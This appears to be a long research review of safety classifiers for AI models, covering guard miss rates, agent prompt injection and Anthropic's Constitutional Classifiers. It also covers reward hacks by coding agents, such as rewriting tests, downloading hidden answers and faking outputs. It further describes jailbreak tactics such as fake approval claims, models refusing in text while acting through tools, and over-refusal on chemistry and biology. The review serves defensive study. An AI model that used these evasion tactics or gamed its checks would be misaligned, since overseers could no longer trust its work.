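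The table gives miss rates, calculated from the reported recall, for four guards and for GPT-4o, a general-purpose model that the researchers used as a guard.

| Guard | Messaging | Finance | Law | Education | Code | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian 3B | 18% | 14% | 26% | 16% | 45% | 10% |
| WildGuard 7B | 15% | 23% | 36% | 35% | 50% | 14% |
| GPT-4o | 22% | 24% | 44% | 48% | 67% | 10% |
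| Llama Guard 3 8B | 51% | 51% | 51% | 81% | 93% | 30% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 70% | 99% | 99% | 87% | 77% | 48% |

Every guard in the table except ShieldGemma, whose miss rate was high in every domain, missed at least three times as many harmful items in its worst domain as in its best, so a single miss rate does not describe how well a guard performs across domains. IBM's Granite Guardian did well on finance and education. Kang and colleagues suggest that its training focused on regulated business content.

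Llama Guard 3 performed worse in finance than its miss rate alone indicates. Its recall of 49% and F1 of 0.50 imply a precision of about 50%. If half the items are harmful, as the pairing of texts suggests, flagging items at random would be equally precise. The classifier may have been responding to financial topics without distinguishing fraud from lawful advice.

Some of these misses come from narrow policies such as ShieldGemma's, and fixing them requires a new policy that includes the missing rule. Others may come from misleading features, and fixing those requires training examples that break the association between the feature and the label.

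### From chat to agents

Guards for agents have to catch a different kind of harm. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in something the agent reads, such as an email or a web page. The attacker may tell the agent to forward a document or pay a bill, which would be a harmless request if it came from the user.

In *What Can Be Enforced?*, Ray (2026) tested Llama Guard 3 8B on two sets of agent tasks. On 60 hand-picked tool calls (commands that an agent sends to other software), it flagged 85% of the violations and 9% of the permitted calls. On AgentDojo, a benchmark of prompt injections, it flagged 54% of the injected instructions and 10% of the users' own tasks. Ray attributes the gap to the guard's categories, which concern harmful content and only partly match the rules an agent should follow.

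Both sets concern agents, so this doesn't directly compare chat with agents. AgentDojo also has only 35 injected instructions, so the 95% interval for the 54% runs from about 38% to 70%. The guard received only the instructions, without the email or page they came from. An instruction to pay a bill may not contain enough information on its own for any classifier to judge it.

Ray tested whether this missing information helps, using 123 pairs of identical tool calls. One call in each pair followed an instruction from the user, and the other, unauthorised call followed an instruction from untrusted tool output. A 3-billion-parameter model gave the unauthorised call a higher risk score in 15 pairs and the same score in the other 108. A 7-billion-parameter model scored it higher in 116 pairs. A guard for agents therefore needs to receive the source of each instruction and be capable enough to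 use it.

A phrase can mislead a classifier even when it has the right information. Ray added a short claim that an administrator had approved the action to all 35 injected instructions, then tested 11 general-purpose models as classifiers on them. At a fixed threshold, the claim raised the miss rates of eight models by 20 to 60 percentage points. Google's Gemma-2-9B missed 23% without the claim and 80% with it. The miss rate fell for two Claude models, but chance could explain the drop.

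A guard that reads only an agent's text may also miss a harmful tool call, because the text can contain a proper refusal. Cartagena and Teixeira (2026), in *Mind the GAP*, found that all six models they tested sometimes refused a harmful request in text while carrying out the forbidden action through a tool call. *Behavior Beyond Text* (2026) reports that, in some cases, models made unsafe tool calls for 66% of the requests they had refused in chat. Neither paper's result concerns guards, so the point about them is an inference.

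A guard's decisions can also change what it classifies next, because an agent may try something else after a blocked call. In Ray's test of a running agent, a guard cut successful attacks from 45 to 4 in 949 attempts by blocking 78% of all tool calls. The agent completed 18% of its tasks instead of 25%. When Ray repeated 389 attempts with and without this guard, five attacks succeeded only when the guard was running. An error rate measured on a fixed list of actions doesn't include such effects.

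### When an update changes the activations

A classifier can face unfamiliar input even if users and their requests stay the same. A probe reads the guarded model's activations, and an update to that model changes the activations that a given text produces. If the update adds a change ε to the old activations h, the probe's score becomes

σ(w · (h + ε) + b) = σ(w · h + b + w · ε)

The weights w fit the old activations, so the extra term w · ε can raise or lower the score. Suppose w · h + b is 2 for a harmful text, which gives an 88% probability of harm. If w · ε is −4, the sum becomes −2 and the probability falls to 12%. The probe now gives the wrong verdict with the same 88% confidence it had in the right one. Average confidence can therefore stay high while accuracy falls sharply.

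Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*, simulated such changes. They trained a linear classifier on the embeddings of 10,000 online comments, half of them toxic. An embedding is the final activations that a model produces for a text. They added random noise to the test embeddings without retraining the classifier. Its AUC fell from 85% to 50%, which is chance, but its mean confidence fell only from 85% to 73%. The classifier made 72% of its errors with more than 80% confidence.

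The noise was much larger than the paper suggests. Sahoo and colleagues say that a noise level of 0.02 turns each embedding by about 1°, but in the Gaussian version they add noise of that size to each of at least 896 coordinates. With 896 coordinates, the noise has a total length of about 0.02 × √896 = 0.6, compared with 1 for the embedding, and turns the embedding by about 31°. They also report a similar collapse after adding one fixed vector to every embedding. This is hard to explain, because adding a fixed vector should shift all of a linear classifier's scores by nearly the same amount and leave the AUC almost unchanged.

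Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that real updates may change embeddings differently. Their experiment therefore shows how a probe can fail without a drop in confidence, but not how often updates cause such failures. Light fine-tuning might barely change the activations. A newly trained model may represent the same information in different coordinates, which would make the probe's old weights useless. Guards that read text avoid this problem, though an update may still change the style of the responses they read.

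### Retraining, broader data and written policies

Developers usually correct for a misleading feature by retraining the classifier on examples that break the association, such as polite harmful answers and angry harmless ones. Pairs like those in GuardSet-X can break an association with topic because both texts in a pair share one. Retraining helps with the associations developers have thought of, but the new examples can also introduce another misleading feature. Redwood suspected this had happened when its classifier seemed to detect signs of the contractors' rewriting.

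Retraining can also make a guard worse on rules it used to enforce. Llama Guard 2 caught 60% of the violations of the EU's data-protection law in GuardSet-X, the 8-billion-parameter Llama Guard 3 caught 25%, and Llama Guard 4 caught 3%. Kang and colleagues found that newer versions of a guard covered more kinds of risk but could do worse on common ones. An operator therefore has to rerun old tests as well as new ones.

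Sahoo and colleagues recommend retraining probes after every update to the guarded model and testing them on fresh labelled examples. The labels are needed because average confidence may not reveal a failure. This check takes few resources compared with training a language model, and it is useful whether or not the simulated noise was realistic.

Another possible remedy is a guard that reads a written policy. Two of the six guards in LatchBio's test were given a policy on biological threats. gpt-oss-safeguard caught 8 of the 33 dangerous requests and flagged 11 of the 40 routine tasks. Its written reasoning often referred to the policy and to research with both peaceful and harmful uses, but it classified the dangerous requests as harmless in 84% of its attempts. The other guard, Mistral's Shieldstral, had an AUC of 0.41, so it tended to score routine tasks as more dangerous than the dangerous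 requests.

Recognising a concealed biological threat takes specialist knowledge, even when a guard has a policy specifying what to look for. LatchBio tried only one policy text, and a more detailed one might have helped. Even so, the result is a reason not to assume that a guard can enforce any policy it can read.

### Formal guarantees and their limits

Tests cover only the inputs that somebody thought to try, so some researchers attempt to prove that a classifier will flag every input of a certain kind. Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Red-Teaming*, did this for three toxicity classifiers they had trained from BERT, GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B. They recorded the final activations for 10,000 harmful texts and drew a box around them, with a lower limit l and an upper limit u for each coordinate. The lowest score in the box, before the squeezing function, is

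z_min = Σ min(wᵢlᵢ, wᵢuᵢ) + b

If the lowest score in the box is above the threshold, the classifier flags every point in the box. For example, suppose a classifier has two coordinates with weights 2 and −1, and b = 0. If the first coordinate ranges from 1 to 3 and the second from 0 to 1, the lowest score is 2 − 1 = 1, or a probability of 73%, so a classifier with a 50% threshold flags the whole box. If the second coordinate can reach 4, the lowest score is −2, or 12%, and the proof fails.

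The proof failed for all three classifiers, even when the researchers used several smaller boxes. A failed proof doesn't by itself show that a harmful text can get through, because a box may contain combinations of activations that no text produces. In this case harmful texts did get through. Each classifier gave some of the original 10,000 texts scores between 0.002 and 0.07, which the researchers could have found without a proof by running the classifiers on those texts. The Llama classifier had nevertheless caught all 100 harmful items in an ordinary test, a result compatible with a miss rate of up to about 3%.

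Kezins and colleagues also fitted bell-shaped distributions to the harmful activations and calculated what share would score above the threshold. At thresholds chosen to balance the two kinds of error, this share was 90% for GPT-2, 80% for Llama and 55% for BERT. A lower threshold raised BERT's share to 100%, but BERT then flagged 59 of 100 harmless test items. These shares depend on how well the fitted distributions describe real activations. At the threshold where its calculated share was 55%, BERT caught 86 of the 100 harmful test items.

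Both methods check only the last step of the classifier and apply only to the kinds of harm found in the 10,000 texts. For example, even a perfect certificate for toxic comments would not cover weapons instructions.

Conformal calibration guarantees a limit on the average miss rate, whatever the distribution of scores. The operator collects n harmful examples and sets the threshold at the k-th lowest of their scores, where k is (n + 1) times the acceptable miss rate, rounded down. With 99 examples and an acceptable rate of 5%, the threshold is the fifth-lowest score, and on average at most 5% of new harmful items will score below it.

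With fewer than 19 examples, the only rule that guarantees a miss rate of at most 5% is to block everything. Ray found this for all 23 models tested on AgentDojo, because only half of its 35 injected instructions served as examples. At an acceptable miss rate of 10%, Gemma-2-9B missed 1% of the injected instructions but blocked 78% of the users' own tasks.

The guarantee also assumes that new harmful items are of the same kind as the examples, so it no longer holds when the content or setting changes. Ray shows how to account for an attacker who can alter the text, but the operator then needs a proven limit on how much any alteration can raise the miss rate. Testing particular phrases, such as the false claim of approval, can't provide that limit.

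A program can guarantee that a rule is followed if it can check the rule without interpreting language. Ray gives the example of a daily cap on payments to each recipient, which a program can enforce by adding up the amounts and blocking any payment that would exceed the cap. For a ban on emailing personal data to unapproved recipients, a program can check the recipient against a list, but a classifier still has to decide whether the message contains personal data.

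## Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, from research to public release

Anthropic runs classifiers on its Claude models to stop them from helping anyone build chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The company calls them Constitutional Classifiers, after the written rules used to generate their training data. Two papers by its researchers describe how the classifiers work, how much computing they require and how well they withstood paid testers' attempts to get past them. In June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public with classifiers covering a much wider range of topics, and users soon complained about false alarms.

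### Rules, synthetic examples and two classifiers

In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) start with a constitution, a plain-language list of what the guarded model may and may not help with. In the chemical-weapons version, the forbidden categories include acquiring and purifying restricted chemicals, while the permitted ones include high-school chemistry and the properties of household chemicals.

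A language model without safety training then writes requests in each category, along with harmful and harmless answers. The researchers translate and reword these examples, apply known jailbreak styles to them, and add harmless text collected from contractors. To cover a new danger, they can change the constitution and generate new examples without waiting for people to label thousands of conversations.

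Including examples from the permitted categories also helped the classifiers catch harmful content, improving robustness by over 40% at a fixed limit on false alarms. A classifier that can't distinguish chemistry homework from weapons chemistry needs a high threshold for flagging content to let the homework through, so it misses more of the weapons chemistry.

The 2025 system has an input classifier, which reads the request, and an output classifier, which reads the answer as the guarded model writes it. After every token (a word or part of a word), the output classifier estimates how likely the complete answer is to be harmful. Training gradually shifts from using the current estimate to using the highest one so far, because stopping an answer can't be undone. For example, if the first three estimates are 10%, 80% and 30%, the highest estimate at the third token is 80%, so that is used instead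 of 30%.

For the chemical-weapons version, the researchers built both classifiers from a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku with no safety training. Starting from the safety-trained version gave worse results. Sharma and colleagues suggest that general safety training gives a model a broader standard of harm, such as treating all talk of explosives as dangerous, which conflicts with the narrower constitution.

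### What the 2025 system caught and what it cost

An early prototype was hard to break but refused far too many requests. About 183 active testers spent an estimated 4,720 hours trying to make it answer ten weapons-related questions, for rewards of up to $15,000. None of their 113 reports had answers to all ten that were at least half as detailed as an unprotected model's. The prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai.

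The testers had to get answers to ten questions because building a weapon takes many steps. If an attacker has a 60% chance of getting each answer, and the chances are independent, they will get all ten only 0.6% of the time. A universal jailbreak, a single method that works on nearly every question in a field, removes this protection because the classifier's misses are no longer independent.

To compare the layers of defence, the researchers reran a random tenth of the testers' prompts:

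| Protection | Prompts that got a harmful answer |
|---|---|
| None | about 16% |
| Safety training | about 14% |
| Safety training and input classifier | 2% |
| Safety training and both classifiers | 0.5% |

Together, the classifiers stopped all but about one in 28 of the safety-trained model's failures. The output classifier stopped three quarters of the failures that got past the input classifier, so the two didn't simply fail on the same prompts. Even the unprotected model's failure rate was low, probably because testers had changed the meaning of many questions to get them past the classifiers.

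For the chemical-weapons version, the researchers expanded the permitted categories, added training data and reset the thresholds. They then tested it with automatically composed jailbreaks, including kinds that were absent from the training data. The success rate fell from 86% without classifiers to 4.4% with them, according to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*. The classifiers therefore missed about 5% of the jailbreaks that would otherwise have succeeded. This estimate applies only to these attacks, which all targeted the same ten questions.

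Special training also worked better than prompting here. Sharma and colleagues used the larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet as a classifier by giving it written instructions and, in one variant, 32 worked examples. It caught fewer attacks than the trained Haiku classifiers, refused more ordinary conversations and cost more to run.

The trained classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 Claude.ai conversations. That increase is only 19 conversations, so given sampling error alone, the true figure could plausibly be between roughly 0.2 and 0.6 points. The classifiers also increased the computation needed to run the guarded model by 23.7%.

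### False alarms on chemistry questions

Most refusals affected people who asked about chemistry. Sharma and colleagues picked 1,000 chemistry conversations from WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot chats. Claude itself refused 3.6% of them, and the classifiers blocked another 3.4%, about nine times the increase in refusals they caused in general traffic.

The false-alarm rate was much higher for advanced material. It was 1.50% on chemistry questions from MMLU, a broad exam-style test, but 26.05% on graduate-level chemistry questions written by experts for GPQA, so a research chemist could lose about one answer in four.

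Sharma and colleagues attribute the gap to the classifier's limited knowledge of chemistry. In support, they found that larger classifiers generally raised fewer false alarms on both tests when robustness was fixed at 20%. However, a classifier in use has to catch far more than that, and the benefit of size may differ at a stricter setting.

A larger classifier also takes more compute per message. The 2026 system reduces the total by running its larger classifier on only a small part of the traffic.

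### The 2026 system, step by step

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) note in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that separate input and output classifiers can miss requests and answers that look harmless apart but are harmful together. They therefore replaced the two classifiers with one exchange classifier, which scores the request and then keeps scoring the exchange as the answer grows. The existing input classifier could do this without special training, but it was larger than the old output classifier and now had to process the answers too, so computation rose by 50%.

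Attacks that got past the older classifiers often made the model's answers worse. One method cut Claude Opus 4's accuracy on difficult science questions from 74% to 49%, and another cut it to 32%. An exchange that the classifiers miss may therefore contain a worse answer than the unguarded model would give. Cunningham and colleagues don't rely on this, since the difference between the two methods suggests that others could reduce accuracy less.

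#### Escalating instead of refusing

To reduce the computation required, the researchers built a cascade. In its first version, a small text classifier screened all traffic and sent about 10% of it to a classifier three times its size. Together with newer models and more efficient software, this cut computation to less than a fifth of what the exchange classifier used.

A false alarm from the small screening classifier only uses some extra computation, so the operator can set its threshold low enough to catch nearly everything harmful. In the final version, the screening stage escalated about 5.5% of traffic and the system flagged 0.05%. Out of a million queries, about 55,000 would have received a closer check and 500 would have been refused. If the screening stage had refused queries itself at the same threshold, it would have refused all 55,000.

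The second stage can't correct the screening stage's misses, because it never receives those exchanges. The recall of the whole cascade is

recall of the screening stage × recall of the second stage on what it receives

If the cascade's two stages catch 99% and 95% of the harmful exchanges that reach them, the cascade catches 94% overall. Cunningham and colleagues set the small classifier's threshold so that it flagged the vast majority of attacks from earlier internal tests. That threshold works only as long as new attacks resemble the old ones.

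#### A probe that follows the answer

The final version replaces the small text classifier with a linear probe, which reads the guarded model's activations from all layers. For an open model with 27 billion parameters, such a probe needs about 377,000 operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion operations per token, over 20,000 times as many.

The probe produces a score z for each token, before the squeezing function turns it into a probability. Single tokens can produce misleading spikes, so during training the researchers average the last 16 scores:

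z̄ₜ = (zₜ + zₜ₋₁ + … + zₜ₋₁₅) / 16

If one token scores 8, which alone would mean a 99.97% probability of harm, and the 15 before it score −2, the average is about −1.4, or 20%, so the spike alone doesn't stop the answer. In use, the system keeps a running average that gives recent tokens more weight, which requires storing only one number instead of 16.

Training is also difficult because each example has one label for the whole exchange, but the probe has to judge every token. If two exchanges have the same harmless opening and one later turns harmful, counting every token equally would push the probe towards 50% throughout the opening, because half the examples with that opening are labelled "harmful".

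The researchers avoid this by weighting the tokens:

loss = Σ wₜ × penaltyₜ, where wₜ = exp(z̄ₜ) / Σ exp(z̄ₛ)

The penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability the probe gives the correct label, and the sum in the denominator runs over all tokens in the exchange. With averaged scores of −3, −3 and 2, the last token gets nearly 99% of the weight. The probe can therefore score the opening of a harmful exchange as harmless with almost no penalty, while a single confident false alarm in a harmless exchange gets most of the weight and a large penalty. This weighting suits a system in which a single flag stops the answer.

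The researchers tested the probe on about 7,000 attempts by testers whose work they had never used to train classifiers. Smoothing and weighting each improved the results, and using both worked best. They compared the probe with two text classifiers, setting all three to refuse 0.1% of WildChat. With the probe alone, about 1.4% of attempts succeeded, which was better than the small classifier and almost as good as the larger one. However, the probe flagged more harmless scientific requests, which is another reason to let it escalate rather than refuse.

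#### Combining two kinds of evidence

When the probe's score passes its threshold, a text classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5 reads the exchange. The final score is

z_final = 0.55 × z_probe + 0.45 × z_classifier

If the probe's score is 2 and the classifier's is −1, the result is 1.1 − 0.45 = 0.65, or a 66% probability. Neither score alone determines the outcome of an escalated case unless it is extreme enough to outweigh the other.

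Averaging two classifiers' scores helps most when the classifiers make different mistakes. On the testers' attempts, the probe's scores were less correlated with the larger text classifier's scores than the two text classifiers' scores were with each other. Combining the probe with the larger text classifier blocked more attacks than combining the two text classifiers, and used less compute. This agrees with Yang's result for checks on agents, where adding a rule layer to a language model judge helped much more than adding another language model.

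The correlation measures how similarly the classifiers rank all attempts, so it isn't the error correlation ρ and can't be used in the joint-failure formula. It also doesn't measure how much the classifiers' errors overlap with the guarded model's. A probe reads that model's activations, so a request that the model misunderstands could mislead the probe as well.

### Reading the results

Cunningham and colleagues compare four systems. They record a serious failure when a tester's method gets a system to answer more than five of eight weapons-related questions, each in at least half the detail an unprotected model gives.

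| System | Computing cost (older design = 100) | Serious failures found | Testers' attempts | Failures per million attempts | Share of traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Cascade of two text classifiers | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Cascade with probe | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 5.1 | 0.050% |

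Anthropic estimates that the final system adds about 1% to the computing needed to run Claude Opus 4, compared with 23.7% for the 2025 classifiers.

#### Refusals

Anthropic also describes refusals as falling 87%, from 0.38% to 0.05%, but the two figures measure different things. The 0.38% is the increase in refused conversations for classifiers that covered only chemical weapons, while the 0.05% is a share of queries, and a conversation can contain many queries. When Cunningham and colleagues rebuilt the older design with new thresholds, it refused 0.073% of traffic. The final system refuses about a third less than that.

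The final system also refuses more queries than the two intermediate ones. It refuses about 140 more per million than the cascade of text classifiers, but needs only an eighth of the computation. These figures aren't strictly comparable, because the systems guarded different Claude models.

The paper defines the 0.05% as the share of all queries refused, although Anthropic's summary describes it as a refusal rate "on harmless queries". Some of the refused queries may have asked for help with weapons, so 0.05% is an upper limit on false alarms as a share of traffic. Precision is unknown, but if one query in 100,000 were a real weapons request, at most 2% of the refusals would be correct.

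The refusal rate also doesn't measure how much harmful content the classifiers miss. The researchers measured it by running the classifiers on real queries for a month without acting on the verdicts, which shows only how often the classifiers would interrupt users. Harmful queries are too rare for people to find the missed ones by labelling random traffic.

#### Failures found by testers

Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system and found one serious failure. Nobody found a method that got it to answer all eight questions with at least half the detail of an unprotected model. Of the four systems, it had the lowest rate of serious failures per attempt.

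But that rate is based on a single failure, so it is very uncertain. The exact 95% interval runs from 0.1 to 28 per million attempts, which includes the older design's 18.7. If both systems were equally easy to break, a gap at least this large in favour of the final one would occur about 15% of the time. The evidence for exchange classifiers as a group is stronger. The three systems that use them had 8 serious failures in 993,000 attempts, compared with 13 in 695,000 for the older design. Chance alone would produce a gap this large in their favour about 4% of the time. Both calculations treat attempts as independent, but testers often use many attempts to refine one idea, so the real uncertainty is greater.

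Changes to the testing programme could have affected the results in either direction. For the two cascades, Anthropic raised the top reward to $35,000, replaced four of the eight questions and gave testers the old questions with their marking schemes. The larger reward and extra material should have helped testers find failures, which would make the improvement look smaller than it was. The new questions could have been easier or harder than the ones they replaced.

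The time needed to find a failure does not clearly separate the four systems either. Cunningham and colleagues report that the one failure in the final system took 30 hours to find, the longest minimum time of the four. But because there was only one failure, 30 hours is also the final system's average, which is shorter than the 33-hour average for the cascade of text classifiers.

Experts working outside the reward programme found universal jailbreaks for that earlier cascade, using automated tools and substantial effort. The 2025 classifiers had also failed at least once after the prototype test. According to TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*, a participant in the reward programme found one universal jailbreak, which Anthropic patched after paying them $25,000.

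Anthropic has since automated part of the search for jailbreaks. In its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), it reports that it met its goal of building an internal method at least as good at finding jailbreaks as all its reward-programme participants combined. It compared the method with programmes that tested its biological-weapons classifiers between April and September 2026. Automated attacks are easy to repeat after every update, but a classifier that becomes good at resisting one attacker may not resist others.

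### OpenAI's two-stage biology filter

OpenAI also uses two stages, the first of which needs less compute, but its first stage has a different task. Cunningham and colleagues write that a fast classifier determines whether the content is about biology, and if it is, a more capable classifier checks whether it is dangerous. Anthropic's probe is meant to detect harmful exchanges and jailbreak attempts directly.

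OpenAI's first stage filters by topic, which is usually easier to recognise than danger, but it escalates every biology question it recognises. If 4% of a million messages were about biology, the second stage would have to check about 40,000, nearly all of them harmless. A probe trained on harm can pass most homework questions without further checks, but it may also pass a dangerous request that looks like ordinary research. A topic filter would escalate that request, but could miss one whose connection with biology isn't obvious.

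OpenAI's and Anthropic's test results are hard to compare because they measure different things. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 gives an early recall of 93.5% for its safeguards on key prompts from biology red-teamers. Anthropic mainly measures how many attempts testers need to find a method that works on most of eight questions. A system could miss 6.5% of individual prompts and still have no universal jailbreak, or miss very few of the prompts in a test and have one method that defeats it every time.

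### Claude Fable 5

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, its most capable public model at the time. It released Mythos 5, the same model without some of the safeguards, only to selected organisations. Fable's classifiers covered cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation, which means using a model's answers to train a competing one. Earlier biology classifiers had blocked only a narrow set of weapons-related requests. Fable's classifiers blocked most requests about biology and chemistry, because Anthropic no longer thought blocking the narrow set was enough for a model this capable.

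When a classifier flagged a request, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answered it and the user got a notice. A false alarm does less harm with this fallback than with a refusal, which justifies lowering the threshold roughly in proportion. An operator who would refuse requests above a 1% probability of harm should lower the threshold to about 0.1% if a needless fallback is only a tenth as bad as a needless refusal. This assumes that the older model can't do comparable harm with the same request.

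Anthropic said that the safeguards triggered in under 5% of sessions on average. This figure can't be compared directly with the 0.05% of queries in the January paper, because a session may include many requests. With 20 independent requests per session, a fallback rate of 0.25% per request would affect about 5% of sessions. The rate also varies widely between users. Someone who only writes business software may never see a fallback, while a biologist could see one in almost every session.

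In testing before the launch, outside testers found no universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours of a reward programme, although the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a short trial. One external partner also found that Fable complied with none of its harmful single-message requests about cyberattacks. Anthropic's announcement doesn't give the number of requests, so it's unclear how low a miss rate this result can support.

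#### Complaints about false alarms

Users quickly found harmless requests that triggered the classifiers. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that the question "What is protein?" led to a fallback the day after the launch, though the model soon answered it normally. According to the Italian technology site IlSoftware.it, the immunologist Derya Unutmaz said standard cancer terminology had set off the safeguards. Security specialists also complained of frequent false alarms.

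These cases don't give an error rate, because people post about surprising refusals and rarely about normal answers. They do fit the classifier's design, because Anthropic had chosen to block most biology. Many of the false alarms would therefore have occurred even if the classifier had applied that policy perfectly.

Another safeguard drew stronger criticism because users couldn't detect it. Anthropic had planned to give worse answers, without telling users, to requests that appeared to be about developing advanced language models. Critics objected that researchers couldn't trust their tests of the model anymore. Within about a day, Anthropic switched to a visible fallback. This also helps with measuring errors, because users can notice and report false alarms.

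#### Later adjustments

Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes a correction made in August. The company rewrote the constitution to detail more permitted harmless uses, asked experts for comments, generated new training data and retrained the classifier. In Anthropic's own tests, biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85%. Users could ask about lab results, symptoms and coursework with far fewer interruptions. Requests in virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to a less capable model, by then Claude Opus 5.

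The 85% drop in fallbacks could come from a more accurate classifier, a higher threshold, or both. A higher threshold would also let more harmful content through. Anthropic says the classifier got better at telling harmless requests from ambiguous ones, and says it checked that the new version still generally caught harmful content. But it gives no miss rate before or after the change, so outsiders can't tell how much of the drop came from better classification and how much from accepting more risk.

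Anthropic reports that the cybersecurity safeguards for Fable 5.1, released in September, produce 60% fewer false positives, partly because users may now search for software vulnerabilities, though not develop ways to exploit them. Some requests that the earlier policy blocked are now allowed, so the drop does not establish that the classifier itself improved.

Claude Opus 5 uses much the same architecture as the January 2026 system. According to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, a probe reads the activations on every request and passes suspicious cases to a model that judges input and output together. The checks also cover files, search results and connected tools, any of which can cause a fallback, so a user may trigger a false alarm with a document they haven't read. Even so, cybersecurity fallbacks are less common than on Fable 5.

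Anthropic verifies professional biologists through its Life Sciences Verification Program, which gives approved users access to models with more permissive biology safeguards. A vaccine researcher and someone with a harmful aim can ask about a virus in the same words, and a better text classifier can't tell them apart. Verification adds information that isn't in the text. If harmful intent is rarer among approved users, the same question is less likely to lead to harm when one of them asks it, so fewer of their questions should exceed the harm threshold.

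#### Misuse that classifiers miss in use

A classifier cannot catch harmful exchanges that it doesn't screen, however high its recall on test prompts. According to Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, Anthropic disclosed in its own risk report that the biological-weapons classifiers had been off for 133 million exchanges with contractors over 11 months. The 2025 prototype had a smaller fault of this kind, which let testers receive up to 128 more tokens after the output classifier had flagged an answer. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that companies have to test the whole system, including the software that connects the classifier to the model.

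Some users also get past working classifiers. McPhillips reports in *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons* that in September 2026 Anthropic described five cases of biological research that could have supported weapons development. The users had hidden the purpose of their work to avoid the safeguards, and the company blocked their accounts. The miss rate can't be calculated from these cases, because nobody knows how many others went unnoticed.

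To find more potentially harmful conversations, Anthropic has the guarded model assess each conversation right after answering. Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*, report that Fable 5 flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier considered potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, at a false-positive rate of 1%. The check takes little extra compute because the model has already processed the conversation and only needs to write a short verdict.

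The 78% measures agreement with another classifier, so it would equal recall only if that classifier were always right. Khullar and colleagues' experiments with code also give a reason for caution about self-assessment, since models rated their own work less accurately in the conversation where they had produced it. But Zhang and colleagues report that self-assessment has revealed large-scale misuse that other methods had missed.

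A false-positive rate of 1% would be far too high for refusals. It can be acceptable for self-assessment because self-assessment flags conversations for later review and doesn't block them, as Business Today's *Anthropic explains how Claude flags conversations that may involve harmful activity* reports. The model also gives each flagged conversation a priority score so reviewers can start with the most serious ones. The disadvantage is that the user already has the answer before anyone reviews the conversation.

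Later review can also reveal a pattern across requests that look harmless individually, but the company usually has to keep the conversations to do this. Anthropic introduced 30-day storage for Fable 5 partly for this reason, but some business customers want it to keep nothing. Kovacs (2026) reports in *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse* that Anthropic opened a public test of a system for these customers in November 2026. The system looks for misuse spread over many requests, while the conversation data stays in the customer's own cloud.

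## Detecting reward hacks in the work of coding agents

Anthropic's classifiers screen for content that is dangerous in itself. A reward hack, in which an agent earns a high score without doing the intended task, may contain no such content. The agent may use only ordinary programming commands, and the tests pass. A classifier therefore has to judge whether the agent did what the user wanted.

### Why a hack is harder to label than a harmful text

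Suppose a shop's program should take 10% off orders of £100 or more. A test checks that an order of exactly £100 costs £90, but the program charges £100 because it gives the discount only to orders above £100. One agent corrects the program, while another instead changes the 90 in the test to 100. The test passes in both cases, so an automatic grader gives both agents full marks.

If the shop had just decided to give the discount only above £100, the program would be right and the test out of date. Changing 90 to 100 in the test would then be the correct repair, although the edit is identical to the cheat. A classifier that receives only the edit can't get both cases right, because it needs the shop's rule as well. If the task description leaves the rule out, a person can't label the edit with confidence either.

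Scores don't help with labelling reward hacks, because a successful hack also gets a good score. *BenchShield* (Zheng, Di and colleagues, 2026) describes two runs (complete attempts at a task) in which an agent had to work out which billing records belonged to the same customer. In one run, the agent wrote a program that matched the records. In the other, it found the task's public repository, downloaded the hidden answers and converted them to the required format. Both runs earned the full reward, and neither submitted file showed how the agent had produced it.

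An agent can attempt a reward hack and fail. If it deletes one failing test but another test still fails, it gets a low score even though it tried to cheat. Whoever labels the run has to decide whether the classifier should flag all attempted hacks or only successful ones.

Reviewers can disagree about whether an edit to a test is cheating. In *HACKTRACE*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) labelled 173,561 runs by a coding model, mostly using GPT-5.4 as the judge. A person who checked 305 of the labels, with a language model's help in reading the code, agreed with 97% of them. In five of the nine disagreements, the label counted an edit to a test file as cheating and the person did not.

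### With and without the agent's reasoning

A common way to detect hacks is to give a language model the record of a run and ask how suspicious the run looks. In *Terminal Wrench*, Bercovich, Segal and colleagues (2026) tested this on 3,632 hacks. They gave agents 1,860 command-line tasks from five public benchmarks and told them to look for ways to pass the tests without solving the task. After two rounds of attempts, the researchers confirmed that 331 of the tasks could be hacked.

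The agents were Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4. In 2,243 of the hacks, the agent's program passed the tests but did no real work. In 1,071, the agent made up the expected output, and in 428 it replaced or altered system tools or standard software. Some hacks fall into several of these categories.

GPT-5.4 then gave each run a suspicion score between 0 and 1. It scored every hack in three versions, and the researchers compared these scores with the ones it gave 2,352 honest runs. The last column of the table is calculated from the recall figures.

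| What the judge received about the hacks | AUC | Hacks caught at 5% false alarms | Hacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full reasoning and actions | 0.97 | 82% | about 640 |
| Actions, with mentions of hacking removed from the reasoning | 0.95 | 62% | about 1,380 |
| Actions and their results only | 0.92 | 44% | about 2,030 |

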